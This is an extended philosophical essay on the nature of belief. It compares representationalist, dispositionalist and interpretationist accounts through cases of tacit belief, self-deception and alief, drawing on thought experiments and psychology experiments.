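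The two accounts disagree about people who fail to draw an obvious conclusion from what they already believe. Ines has a flight at six on Sunday morning, and she has read that the first Sunday train to the airport leaves at seven. She remembers both facts when asked, yet she has bought a ticket for the train. What she has stored obviously implies that the train will get her there too late, so on Field's account she seems to believe that it will. On Crimmins's account she does not, because she would have booked a taxi if she had believed it explicitly.

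| Does Ines believe that... | If only stored beliefs count | If obvious consequences count | If being "as if" she believed it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| her flight leaves at six? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4,871 is greater than 12? | No | Yes | Yes |
| the train will get her there too late? | No | Yes | No |
| 4,871 is greater than 67 × 72? | No | Doubtful | No |

Crimmins's answer about the train seems better. Someone sympathetic to Field could reply that a consequence isn't obvious to Ines unless she would draw it without prompting, but this makes his account much more like Crimmins's. How beliefs are stored also matters. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe a theory on which people keep their beliefs in separate fragments, so that a change in one fragment need not affect beliefs in another, even logically related ones. If this is right, we should expect lapses like Ines's, and we can't reliably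 tell what a person believes by working out what follows from everything she has stored.

In 1986 William Lycan examined several accounts of tacit belief and pointed out the problem that ease of derivation comes in degrees. Ines can see immediately that 4,871 is greater than 12. She has to look a little harder to see that it is greater than 4,817, and she might need half a minute to work out that it is greater than 67 × 72, which is 4,824. We could stipulate that she already believes whatever she can derive within two seconds, but there is no good reason to choose two seconds rather than one or three. With any such limit, she would also lose countless beliefs about numbers when she is tired and regain them when she is rested. Crimmins faces a similar problem. If Ines had stored the comparison with 4,817, she would presumably answer slightly faster than she does, so he has to say how close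 the resemblance must be for it to be "as if" she had stored it.

The lack of a sharp boundary is not a decisive objection, since some men are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. It does suggest that we should not expect an exact count of someone's beliefs. Crane (2017) goes further and argues that when we ascribe beliefs to people, we give a simplified model of their whole outlook on the world, which may be less definite than our descriptions of it. These ascriptions need not correspond one by one to separate states. There may then be no fact about whether Ines had a separate belief about 4,871 and 12 before anyone asked, although it could still be correct to describe her as believing it.

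We could instead follow Audi's distinction and say that Ines believes only what she has stored. This is a less arbitrary place to draw the line, but it creates a problem for the entailment thesis. It seems just as natural to say that Ines already *knows* that 4,871 is greater than 12 as to say that she already believes it. If she knows it but is only disposed to believe it, she is a counterexample to the thesis, and a much more ordinary one than Kate. A defender of the thesis who counts only stored beliefs must say that Ines did not know that 4,871 is greater than 12 until she thought about it.

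## What makes a state a belief?

Ines has stored the time of her flight and the time of her train, but she has never compared them. Whether she believes the train will get her to the airport too late depends on what belief is. A representationalist will look at what she has stored, a dispositionalist at her dispositions, and an interpretationist at which beliefs make the best sense of her behaviour.

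### The belief box

Representationalists start from an everyday view of memory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then doesn't think about snails for several days. When he and his daughter watch a video about molluscs, he remembers the fact and tells her. It is natural to suppose that something stayed in his head in the meantime and helped cause his remark.

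Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, thought that what stays there is a sentence in a "language of thought", an inner code that all human beings share. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger, which is one reason to expect a code with reusable parts. Other representationalists think that some beliefs are stored more like maps. Moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from everything else, whereas changing one sentence in a list leaves the others as they were. It is therefore easy to see how people could update many beliefs at once if those beliefs are stored like a map, and how Ines could overlook the conflict between her train and her flight if hers are stored like a list.

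Having the sentence is not enough for belief. A farmer who wants it to rain and a farmer who believes that it is raining both represent rain. Philosophers picture this as two boxes, a belief box and a desire box, either of which can hold the same sentence. What puts a sentence in the belief box is its *functional role*, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four connections that philosophers often take to be typical of belief:

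- Looking at a red shirt in good light causes the belief that it is red.
- Thinking about Q and "if Q then P", when one believes both, causes the belief that P.
- Believing that an action will bring about something one wants causes an intention to do it, unless one has a stronger desire not to.
- Believing that P leads one to say that P when one wants to speak sincerely.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, stress that the boxes are a metaphor, not places in the brain. The metaphor explains why people can hope, doubt or want the same things they can believe, but it implies nothing about how memory is organised.

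Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue mainly that stored representations explain facts about belief that dispositions merely describe. For example, in a 1956 card-sorting experiment, people told to make a pile of the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that the second group had to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before they could match a card to the task. A dispositionalist who says that the second group is disposed to sort slowly has described this result without explaining it.

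They also rely on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend some time turning knobs, a dull and pointless task, and then asked them to tell the next participants that it was fun. They paid some of them $1 for this and others $20. Those who got $1 later said that they had liked the task more. The explanation that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum favour runs as follows:

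1. Someone who was paid $1 believes that she lied for almost nothing.
2. She also believes that she is a good person, and a good person would not do that.
3. This conflict is unpleasant, so she removes it, without being aware of doing so, by coming to believe that the task was fun. In that case she didn't lie.

Someone paid $20 has a decent excuse for lying, so she can go on believing that the task was dull. This explanation treats beliefs as inner states that can conflict and cause one another to change. It may not require each belief to be a separate stored sentence, since states of some other form might also conflict.

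### Do people believe whatever they read?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum claim that people form beliefs automatically, even when they don't consciously endorse them. Descartes thought that we understand a statement before deciding whether to accept it, whereas Spinoza thought that understanding it already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a further step. Mandelbaum and Ballarini add that, on the modern version of Spinoza's view, accepting takes no effort but rejecting takes attention. If so, distracting people at the right moment should leave them believing things they would otherwise have rejected.

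Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this prediction. They told people the study was about learning a language, and showed them statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "A tica is a fox". Each statement appeared for eight seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials the experimenters interrupted people while they were taking this in. In a later test, the interruption made people more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true statements as false. Spinoza's view predicts this because, on that view, an interrupted person has accepted the statement but has not had time to reject it.

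But the test measured people's memory for a label. Someone who has forgotten whether a statement was true or false has to guess, and may guess "true" for reasons other than having believed it. We also learn almost nothing if "A tica is a fox" is false, whereas if "The shop is open" is false, we learn that the shop is shut. In later experiments, interruption made people worse at remembering that a statement was false only when its falsity was uninformative, as with the tica. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false, and when they were implausible, the opposite happened. We would expect this if people who had forgotten the label guessed from how likely the statement seemed.

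Gilbert's experiment is therefore weak evidence that people believe whatever they understand. Representationalists do not need this claim, because if people decide what to accept, as Descartes thought, they could still store what they have accepted.

A more serious difficulty is that representationalism seems to require very precise facts about what is stored and what it causes. When Sydney gets up to fetch a beer from the fridge, the representation that causes this might be "there is beer in the fridge", "there is cold beer in the fridge" or "there are two bottles on the bottom shelf". Even nine such details, with ten options each, would give a billion candidates. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls this the problem of causal specification and argues that representationalists mistake a cartoon sketch of the mind for the mind itself.

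Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments can answer questions about what a person has stored. Drawing a conclusion usually takes longer than recalling something, so if someone has stored "there are eight planets" but not "there are fewer than 127 planets", she should be quicker to agree with the first. They admit that speed alone is not decisive, since it can take a long time to recall an old password. Such a test might show whether Sydney had stored that the beer was cold, but not whether that detail helped to get her off the sofa. A representationalist can say there is a fact about this even if we never discover it, just as one particular snowflake may have started an avalanche. But if every stored representation that might have moved her would have led her to do, think and feel exactly the same, it is hard to see why her having the belief should depend on which one did.

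### Skating on thin ice

Gilbert Ryle treated belief as a disposition. In his example, someone who believes that ice is dangerously thin says so, agrees when others say so, and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Ryle called such dispositions "many-track" because they can show themselves in indefinitely many ways, unlike brittleness, which shows itself only when something shatters.

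Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops this into a theory. Each belief has a *dispositional stereotype*, which is the cluster of dispositions that we tend to associate with it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes dispositions of three kinds:

- Behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or offering a guest one.
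- Phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise on finding the fridge empty.
- Cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

To believe that there is beer in the fridge is just to match this stereotype well enough. No single disposition is necessary, just as a tiger can lack stripes or a leg and still be a tiger. Some failures to match don't count against the belief at all. If Joe is stingy and pretends he has no beer, he still believes he has some, because his lie explains why he doesn't offer it. But if he tells a thirsty guest that he has none, and he is neither lying nor confused about the question, we would normally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

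Matching comes in degrees, so some cases will fall in the middle. Ellen studied Spanish at school and will agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet when she talks about a male anarchist, she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine. She would deny the rule if she thought of that word, but usually she doesn't. Schwitzgebel says that Ellen is in between believing the rule and not believing it. She is quite confident of it in some situations and would confidently reject it in others, which is different from being, say, 60% confident. Once we have described all this, he thinks, there is no further question about what she *really* believes. We might say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in an argument, but not if we want to know whether she will get genders right when she speaks Spanish.

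Schwitzgebel originally argued that representationalism cannot allow for in-between cases of belief, because a sentence is either in the belief box or not. That seems too quick, since a representation can be stored but hard to reach, or available for some purposes and not for others. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. As Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out, this is easy to understand if people store beliefs in separate fragments.

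Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, go further and argue that representationalism explains in-between cases better. Suppose a man is gradually forgetting that an old friend's name is Konstantin. He can no longer recall it but would still pick it out of a list. Now suppose Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but doesn't defend this in a debate. Each partly matches the dispositional stereotype for the belief in question. But the first man has trouble retrieving something he has stored, and a hint will help him, whereas Antonio has conflicting beliefs that come into play in different places. A dispositionalist can describe these differences too, since responding to hints is itself a disposition, but can't explain them without saying something about what is going on inside the person.

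Another argument for dispositionalism doesn't depend on in-between cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. He behaves just as a human would in every situation. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, although we have no idea what is in his head. If we later found nothing there that a cognitive scientist would call a representation, we might be astonished, but we would not obviously have to stop saying he believes it.

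### Does a pattern explain anything?

Moore and Botterill's main objection is that a belief does not dispose anyone to do anything in particular, because its effects depend on everything else in the person's mind. Most people who think that a cup contains hemlock will not drink from it, but Socrates did. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may leap out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep. The belief that there is beer in the fridge appears to have a stereotype only because so many people like beer, and a strict teetotaller might respond to it by throwing the beer away. Most people have no desires that would lead them to act on the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are information, which people use in different ways depending on what they want.

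This is a powerful objection to defining belief purely in terms of behaviour. Schwitzgebel doesn't define it that way, and he freely mentions desires and other beliefs when he describes a disposition. (We say that salt dissolves in water without listing every circumstance in which it wouldn't.) Some of the dispositions on his list also depend much less on what a person wants. Almost anyone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be surprised to read that he died in Paris, even if she doesn't care about Napoleon. Moore and Botterill consider mainly what a believer would say if asked, so they understate how much the stereotype includes.

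The other part of the objection is harder to answer. Moore and Botterill think that even if every belief has a stereotype, the stereotype consists of the belief's effects, and the belief is whatever causes them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar point. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass, because something has to hit it, and the structure of the glass then explains the break in detail. Similarly, they argue, a disposition to go to the fridge doesn't get Sydney off the sofa unless some mental event triggers it, and the obvious candidate is the activation of a representation.

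A dispositionalist can reply that we often explain what people do by citing a pattern. Learning that a man is conscientious helps us understand why he has no credit card debt, though nobody supposes that his conscientiousness is an item in his head. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept this example but say that the explanation doesn't identify a mechanism. They are right, but a dispositionalist can agree that there is a mechanism, and even that it involves representations, and deny only that believing consists in having it. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel also allows that the stereotype could come from science rather than common sense. It could then include the discomfort that people feel when they meet contrary evidence. This would let dispositionalists incorporate what psychologists discover about belief, but they would still need to look elsewhere for an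 explanation of those discoveries.

### Making sense of someone

Interpretationists also care about patterns rather than inner structures, but they define the pattern by how well an observer could make sense of it. Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics, as when we predict a diver's path through the air. In the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as it should, as when we predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. In the *intentional stance*, we attribute beliefs and desires to it and predict that it will act rationally in light of them.

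Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, buys tinned food and phones her relatives. If we attribute to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming, these actions make sense together, and we can predict others, such as filling the car with petrol. Someone who knew only how her arms and legs were moving would miss this pattern. For Dennett, to have the belief just is to behave in a complex pattern that we can capture by attributing the belief and could not easily capture otherwise. This explains how we can know so much about what other people believe without knowing anything about their brains.

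Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a stranger whose language we don't know. Suppose she says "nok" whenever it starts to rain. We would naturally guess that "nok" means "it's raining", but it could mean "it's dry" if she is always wrong about the weather. To work out what she means, we need to know roughly what she believes, but we can work out what she believes mainly from what she says. Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, is to assume that she is mostly right and mostly consistent by our own standards. Without some such assumption, we could make any translation fit her behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs to her. For Davidson, a believer is someone we could in principle interpret in this way, which is why he denied that creatures without language have beliefs.

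Both philosophers accept that two equally good interpretations of a person might differ on whether she believes something. In that case, they say, there may be no fact about whether she believes it.

Simple machines are a useful test of Dennett's view. A thermostat switches the heating on below 18 degrees. That description tells us everything it will do, and is just as easy to give as saying that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants to warm it up. We therefore don't need the intentional stance to capture any pattern in its behaviour, and have no good reason to credit it with beliefs. Tracing a good chess program's calculations, by contrast, would take far too long, but we can predict its moves fairly well by supposing that it wants to protect its queen and believes that we won't give up a rook for a pawn. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated program of this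 sort has beliefs. Many people will find that hard to accept, though it could be easier to accept if we add that the program has beliefs about very little.

In 1981 Ned Block described a much more troublesome machine. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on. It would seem to talk about cooking or politics as intelligently as a person. But it only looks up lines, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

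Such a machine could never exist. If there were only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, then after thirty turns the table would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An interpretationist can therefore say that anything we actually meet that talks this well must produce its answers in some cleverer way. But that does not quite answer Block. If believing *just is* being interpretable in a certain way, the impossible machine would have beliefs, and it seems not to. An interpretationist could add that a believer must not work by looking up its answers in a table, but that would be to admit that what goes on inside matters after all. Davidson has a better reply, since he would want to see the machine's words connected with its surroundings, and it has no idea whether it is raining. (Block's defenders can then imagine a robot with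 a table for what it sees as well.)

Representationalists can most easily deny that this machine believes that Paris is the capital of France. It stores an enormous number of conversations that mention this fact, but it doesn't store the fact in a form that it could combine with other facts. If the programmers changed one conversation to say "Lyon", the others would stay the same. Schwitzgebel can also deny that the machine fully believes anything about Paris, provided that it feels no surprise and draws no conclusions. A dispositionalist who considers only behaviour has the same difficulty as Dennett.

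### Did Ben believe that the bridge was closed?

Ben, the driver from the surveys, had read that a bridge was closed but drove towards it the next morning. We can add a little detail to his story and compare him with someone who plainly believes the bridge is closed.

| Situation | Someone who plainly believes it | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| He tells his wife about the email | Says the bridge is closed | Says the bridge is closed |
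| He plans his journey | Chooses another route | Chooses another route |
| He drives to work with music on | Takes the other route | Drives towards the bridge |
| A colleague phones to ask when he'll arrive | Allows for the detour | The story doesn't say |

A dispositionalist doesn't need to explain the case any further. Ben matches the stereotype in the evening and partly fails to match it in the morning. Whether the morning is a brief lapse or an in-between case depends on how much of the rest of the stereotype he fails to match.

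For a representationalist, Ben has stored the information that the bridge is closed but is not using it. Moore and Botterill suggest two explanations. An older belief, that his best route is over the bridge, may still be controlling what he does, or he may simply be driving out of habit. The phone call might help to decide between them. If the older belief is guiding him, he will probably give his usual time of arrival. If he is only driving out of habit, he may well allow for the detour while driving the wrong way. On either explanation, he can still believe that the bridge is closed.

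An interpretationist will look for the beliefs that make the best sense of the whole story. If we say Ben believes the bridge is closed but is distracted by his music, we can explain both the evening and the morning. If we say he changed his mind overnight, we have to say he did so for no reason. So he probably believes it is closed. But if he made the same mistake every day for a month, the two interpretations might be equally good.

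This affects whether Ben is a counterexample to the entailment thesis. It is natural to say he *knew* the bridge was closed, and he might well say so himself when he reached the barrier. If storing the information in a usable form is enough for belief, he also believed it. But if belief required him to match the stereotype as he drove, he may have known it while only half believing it.

All three theorists could agree about everything in the table and about the phone call, and still disagree about whether Ben believed that the bridge was closed. Their disagreement is therefore partly about which facts to call belief, but it is also about what the facts are. If it turned out that nothing in people's heads corresponds to their individual beliefs, a representationalist would have to revise her theory or conclude that Kai never believed anything about snails, while the other two could keep their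 theories unchanged.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that the dispute is merely verbal. In their view, if representations best explain what beliefs do, we should conclude that beliefs are representations, much as chemists concluded that water is H₂O. In 2002, however, Schwitzgebel thought that the different accounts were useful for different purposes. He compared asking which one says what belief really is to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game.

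The comparison with water would be more convincing if all beliefs had the same underlying structure. Moore and Botterill themselves argue that they do not, and that people store what a friend looks like, what lavender smells like and how to get across a city in quite different formats. If all of these are beliefs, it must be because of how people use them rather than how people store them. This brings representationalists much closer to Ryle.

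## Can a person have a belief that they sincerely deny?

Most beliefs that are out of mind are easy to bring back. If we wake a sleeping historian and ask when Rome was founded, she will tell us, and her readiness to answer is a reason to credit her with a belief. But when we ask Tim, the husband who overheard his wife say "I love you" to another man, whether she is unfaithful, the question comes to his mind and he sincerely answers no. His answer is a reason not to credit him with the belief that she is unfaithful. Any reasons to credit him with it have to come from what he does and feels, especially his anxiety when she comes home late.

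People can also act against what they say without hiding anything from themselves. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) quotes a newspaper report about a woman on the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim over a drop of thousands of feet. She gripped the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, and did not dare move towards the transparent middle. Suppose we ask a visitor like her whether the walkway will hold, and she says without hesitation that it will.

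Let p be the claim that each of them denies, which is "my wife is unfaithful" for Tim and "this walkway is dangerous" for the visitor. Schwitzgebel compares five verdicts that philosophers have given on cases of this type, each of which leaves something unexplained.

| Verdict | What it must explain about Tim | What it must explain about the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Believes p | Why he sincerely denies it | Why she steps onto the glass |
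| Believes not-p | Why he is anxious | Why she trembles |
| Believes both | How he fails to notice the conflict | Why her belief in the danger doesn't make her run |
| Shifts between them | Why he can insist and fret at the same time | Why she trembles even while thinking that it is safe |
| Is in between | What makes him anxious | Why she would bet heavily that the glass will hold |

### The husband

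Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on deceiving someone else. A liar believes p and gets his victim to believe not-p, so on this model a self-deceiver must believe both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that result. It seems impossible to knowingly believe both that one's wife is faithful and that she isn't. It also seems impossible to deceive oneself on purpose, since a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

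The first paradox is less serious than it looks, because a person can believe p and also believe not-p without ever considering the two beliefs together. But Tim has to keep them apart even when friends ask him directly about his marriage. Some philosophers explain this by dividing the mind into parts, one of which deceives the other. They then have to explain how the deceiving part works, which may be harder than explaining how Tim keeps his beliefs apart.

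Alfred Mele and others therefore deny that self-deceivers need to believe the unwelcome truth. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edna believes, against strong evidence, that her husband Ed is not having an affair. Her wish for him to be innocent probably affected how she treated the evidence from the start. It is less likely that she first realised he was having an affair and then set out to convince herself that he wasn't.

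Mele thinks this sort of bias depends on which mistake a person most wants to avoid. Josh loves a particular chocolate and would hate to give it up, so he needs a lot of evidence to accept that exploited farmers produce it. If he worked for a fair-trade charity, he would lose credibility by eating such chocolate, so he would accept the bad news more readily. He would want the chocolate to be free of exploitation just as much in either case, so that desire alone does not explain the bias.

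On this account, Tim could believe only that his wife is faithful, and his anxiety would come from a suspicion that she might not be. Mele treats the case of Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist, in the same way. She believes that she does not have cancer, but she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters. She may do these things because she thinks there is a significant chance that she has it.

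But Tim doesn't admit even to a suspicion. He says that his wife would never cheat, and he can't say why he is anxious. Mele lists conditions that are together sufficient for self-deception, and one is that the person *consciously* believes there is a significant chance that the unwelcome claim is true. Tim does not seem to meet this condition. If a suspicion explains his anxiety, he would sincerely deny having it. So on Mele's approach, Tim need not have contradictory beliefs, but he still has an unconscious attitude.

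That attitude could be a suspicion or a belief, since either could make him nervous when she is late. But suppose he also stops planning holidays with her and quietly rents a flat for one. People rarely do that on a suspicion. Some philosophers say he believes that she is unfaithful, and falsely believes that he *believes* she is faithful. His mistake about himself would explain why his denials are sincere. Others object that he is then not really deceived about his wife, and is only avoiding thinking about something he already believes.

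Tim's confidence might instead go up and down, as Chan and Rowbottom suggest in a similar case. Perhaps he is usually 90% confident that his wife is faithful, and this drops to 40% when he overhears the phone call. The drop reminds him how much he wants her to be faithful, so he dwells on signs of her love until his confidence is back up to 80%, which is more than his evidence supports. He doesn't contradict himself, since being 80% confident that she is faithful just means being 20% confident that she isn't. This account would fit Tim if he were calm at some times and miserable at others, but it fits less well if he loudly defends his marriage while his hands are shaking. Schwitzgebel also objects that accounts on which beliefs shift don't tell us what a person believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else.

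Schwitzgebel could say that Tim is in between believing and not believing that his wife is unfaithful. That may well be accurate, but it leaves open whether a suspicion, a belief or a fear is making him anxious.

### The visitor

The visitor to the Skywalk doesn't avoid any evidence, and she will readily admit that her fear is silly. Gendler thinks she clearly believes the walkway is safe. She is standing on it, and she would bet that it is safe and rely on that in her reasoning. If she believed it was about to give way, she would do much more than hesitate. This also counts against saying that she believes both things, because the supposed belief in the danger has no effect on what she says, plans or bets.

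Her belief does not seem to shift either. H. H. Price described people who step into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but who walk under it without qualms when they are about to miss a train. He called this "half-belief", a belief-like state that people throw off when circumstances change. Gendler replies that she could not throw off her fear of the glass. If her child were in danger on the far side of a chasm, she would cross a glass bridge to reach him, but she would still shudder.

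The answer is less obvious when the contrary reactions are more widespread. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Kaipeng accepts the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He goes to some trouble to stay alive, and when a good friend dies he thinks that something terrible has happened. His contrary reactions extend through most of his life and include some of his judgements, while the visitor's are limited to one feeling and a few movements. It is much more tempting to say that he only half believes what he professes.

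### Alief

If the visitor simply believes that she is safe, something else must make her tremble. Gendler calls it an *alief*, a mental state made up of a representation of something, a feeling, and a readiness to act, all linked by association. On the Skywalk, these are the look of a cliff edge, fear, and an urge to retreat. A person's surroundings or thoughts can set off an alief automatically, whether or not she accepts that it is appropriate.

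Gendler's best evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. In one, people saw sugar go into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labelled "cyanide", although they knew this was foolish. In a later version, one label said "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". People were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from that bottle, though the effect was weaker.

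They did not believe that the sugar was poisoned. It is also hard to say they were imagining that it was, since the label suggested the opposite. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off associations with danger, and that the word "not" did little to prevent this.

One objection is that we don't need a new word for this. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, point out that fear and disgust often persist when we know a thing is harmless, and that this was already familiar to everyone. Gendler also has examples without strong emotion. She once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, then rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. But we already have a word for this too, "habit". Gendler would say that "alief" shows what fear, disgust and habit have in common. This would be more convincing if alief's three parts always came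 together, but she allows that some aliefs may lack an obvious feeling or a readiness to act.

Another objection concerns Gendler's claim that beliefs change in response to evidence, whereas aliefs change through habit. Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence too. When he starts parking in a new place, he may immediately start walking the right way out of his office without thinking about it. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, adds that the opinions people put into words often respond poorly to evidence. In one example, Rich says there is nothing wrong with eating meat, and nothing he hears about cruelty will change his mind, but a visit to a slaughterhouse would. In another, a baseball fielder who watches the ball leave the bat uses what he sees to run to the right spot, even though he can't say where the ball will land.

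These examples show that there is no sharp line, though the difference in degree could still be large. Engineering reports on the glass will do little to reduce the visitor's fear, but they could quickly change what she says about its safety. Her fear would probably fade if she crossed the walkway every day. Gendler would attribute this to new associations, but a hundred safe crossings are also quite good evidence that the walkway is safe.

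It is also unclear what aliefs represent. If the visitor's alief represents *that the walkway is dangerous*, it has the same content as a belief, and we need some other reason to deny that it is one. If it only links the sight of a drop with fear and retreat, it is harder to explain why she takes hold of a guard's arm, which is sensible in danger and not much like a reflex. Perhaps she does this because she knows she is frightened and wants to feel steadier, but then ordinary fear and belief are enough to explain it.

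### Hidden beliefs and mere processing

If Tim has a belief that he can't acknowledge, something has to distinguish it from all the other information in his mind that he can't report. For example, English speakers can tell at once that "she" can refer to Anna in "When she got home, Anna was tired" but not in "She said that Anna was tired", though very few can state the rule. Many linguists think that a speaker's mind stores and uses such rules, but it would be odd to say that a four-year-old *believes* them.

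In 1978 Stephen Stich called states of this sort *subdoxastic*, meaning "below belief". He thought that they differ from beliefs in two ways:

- **Access.** A person who believes something will generally say so if we ask her, provided that she is psychologically normal and willing to cooperate. Speakers can't report the rules of their grammar in this way.
- **Inferential integration.** A belief can combine with almost any of a person's other beliefs to produce new ones. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend, poison a rival, or conclude that her field guide is wrong. A stored rule of grammar helps her to speak and understand, and does almost nothing else.

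The second difference is clearest in an example close to one of Stich's. A linguist claims that no language has rules of a certain type, but the rule behind his own use of pronouns is of that type. If he believed the rule, he could easily see that his claim was false. Yet although the rule has guided his speech since childhood, he has to discover it by studying sentences, as a foreigner would.

Tim's hidden state fails the test of access. Stich's test already makes exceptions for people who are paralysed or unwilling to answer, so we could make another for self-deception. Without one, the test would rule out by definition any belief that a person sincerely denies. The test of integration is more informative. Suppose Tim hears that the other man has moved to Australia, and from then on he is calm when his wife is late, though he can't say why. His hidden state would seem to have combined with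 the news. A rule of grammar could not combine with new information in this way, and the visitor's fear does so very poorly, since information about the glass hardly affects it.

Integration also comes in degrees. Marley-Payne argues that even the states we express in words are only imperfectly integrated. Ines, for example, knew the times of her flight and her train and still bought a useless ticket. Some states may therefore be somewhat too isolated to be clear cases of belief, but much less isolated than a rule of grammar.

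### Must an unconscious belief be able to become conscious?

John Searle drew the line differently. According to his *connection principle*, an unconscious state is mental only if it is the kind of thing that could become conscious. His argument, set out around 1990, runs roughly as follows:

1. Mental states represent things in one way rather than another. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, if he has never heard of H₂O.
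2. When a mental state is unconscious, nothing is there except the brain and its workings.
3. Facts about the brain and behaviour do not by themselves settle whether a state represents something as water or as H₂O.
4. So an unconscious state can represent something in a particular way only because it is able to cause a conscious thought that does.
5. Therefore, a state that could not cause any such thought is not mental.

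If he is right, the rules of grammar are not mental at all, because no amount of honesty or effort will bring them to mind. Brain processes only make people speak as if they were following rules. Tim's belief passes the test, as long as something is merely blocking it. But until it becomes conscious, it is only a feature of his brain that could produce a conscious thought. This is close to Pitt's view that sleepers have only dispositions to believe.

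Critics have attacked step 3. If a man goes to the tap when he is thirsty but ignores a bottle labelled "H₂O", his behaviour gives us good reason to say that he wants it under the description "water" but not "H₂O", without our examining his consciousness. Searle would answer that this behaviour is evidence of how the man represents water, but does not *make* him represent it that way. People who think that a state's causes and effects determine its content will disagree, and the argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

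The phrase "could become conscious" is also a problem. If it means that the person could bring the state to mind as things are, then Searle must exclude deeply repressed beliefs. If it means that she could do so once obstacles were removed, then a speaker's unconscious rules of grammar might count as mental too, since we can imagine a surgeon rewiring her brain so that she becomes aware of them. Searle would say that the surgery creates a new conscious state, whereas therapy reveals an old one. But to tell these cases apart, we seem to need to know already which unconscious states are mental, which is what the principle was supposed to determine.

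Crane (2017), in *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, rejects Searle's view more simply, because psychologists routinely refer to unconscious mental processes without difficulty. This is some evidence that such processes exist, but it isn't very strong. Gardeners also say without difficulty that a plant is trying to reach the light, even though plants don't literally try to do anything, and Searle thinks much of psychology is like that.

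### Fish, or a swamp

Searle also objected to a popular picture of the unconscious, in which beliefs are like fish that have the same shape deep under water as they do at the surface. Freud's account of repression encourages this picture, because he held that repressing an idea keeps it from becoming conscious without destroying it. On this picture, if Tim breaks down and says, "I've believed for two years that she was cheating," he is reporting a belief that had the same content all along.

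Crane doubts this. He reads Freud as holding that the unconscious is a very different kind of system from consciousness, with its own principles, and he thinks that therapy partly uncovers a person's motives and partly imposes order on them. He calls a person's whole outlook their *Worldview*, and he thinks we simplify it when we ascribe beliefs, as in the case of Ines and her numbers. He takes a Worldview to be a single complex structure of dispositions. If it were a collection of separate beliefs, he says, it ought to make sense to ask exactly how many there are. We use a proposition to draw attention to part of this structure, much as Rutherford used the solar system to model the atom, and a model can leave out a great deal and still be accurate in the respects that matter.

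Crane finds this attractive, and Daniel Dennett's example of Sam shows why. Sam is an art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Crane adds that Sam has to secretly nominate ten young artists for a prize, and he leaves his son out. Perhaps Sam never thought the paintings were good, or perhaps he does think so but is too scrupulous to favour his own child. Crane thinks there may be no fact about which is right, because Sam's dispositions are confused and no single sentence captures them.

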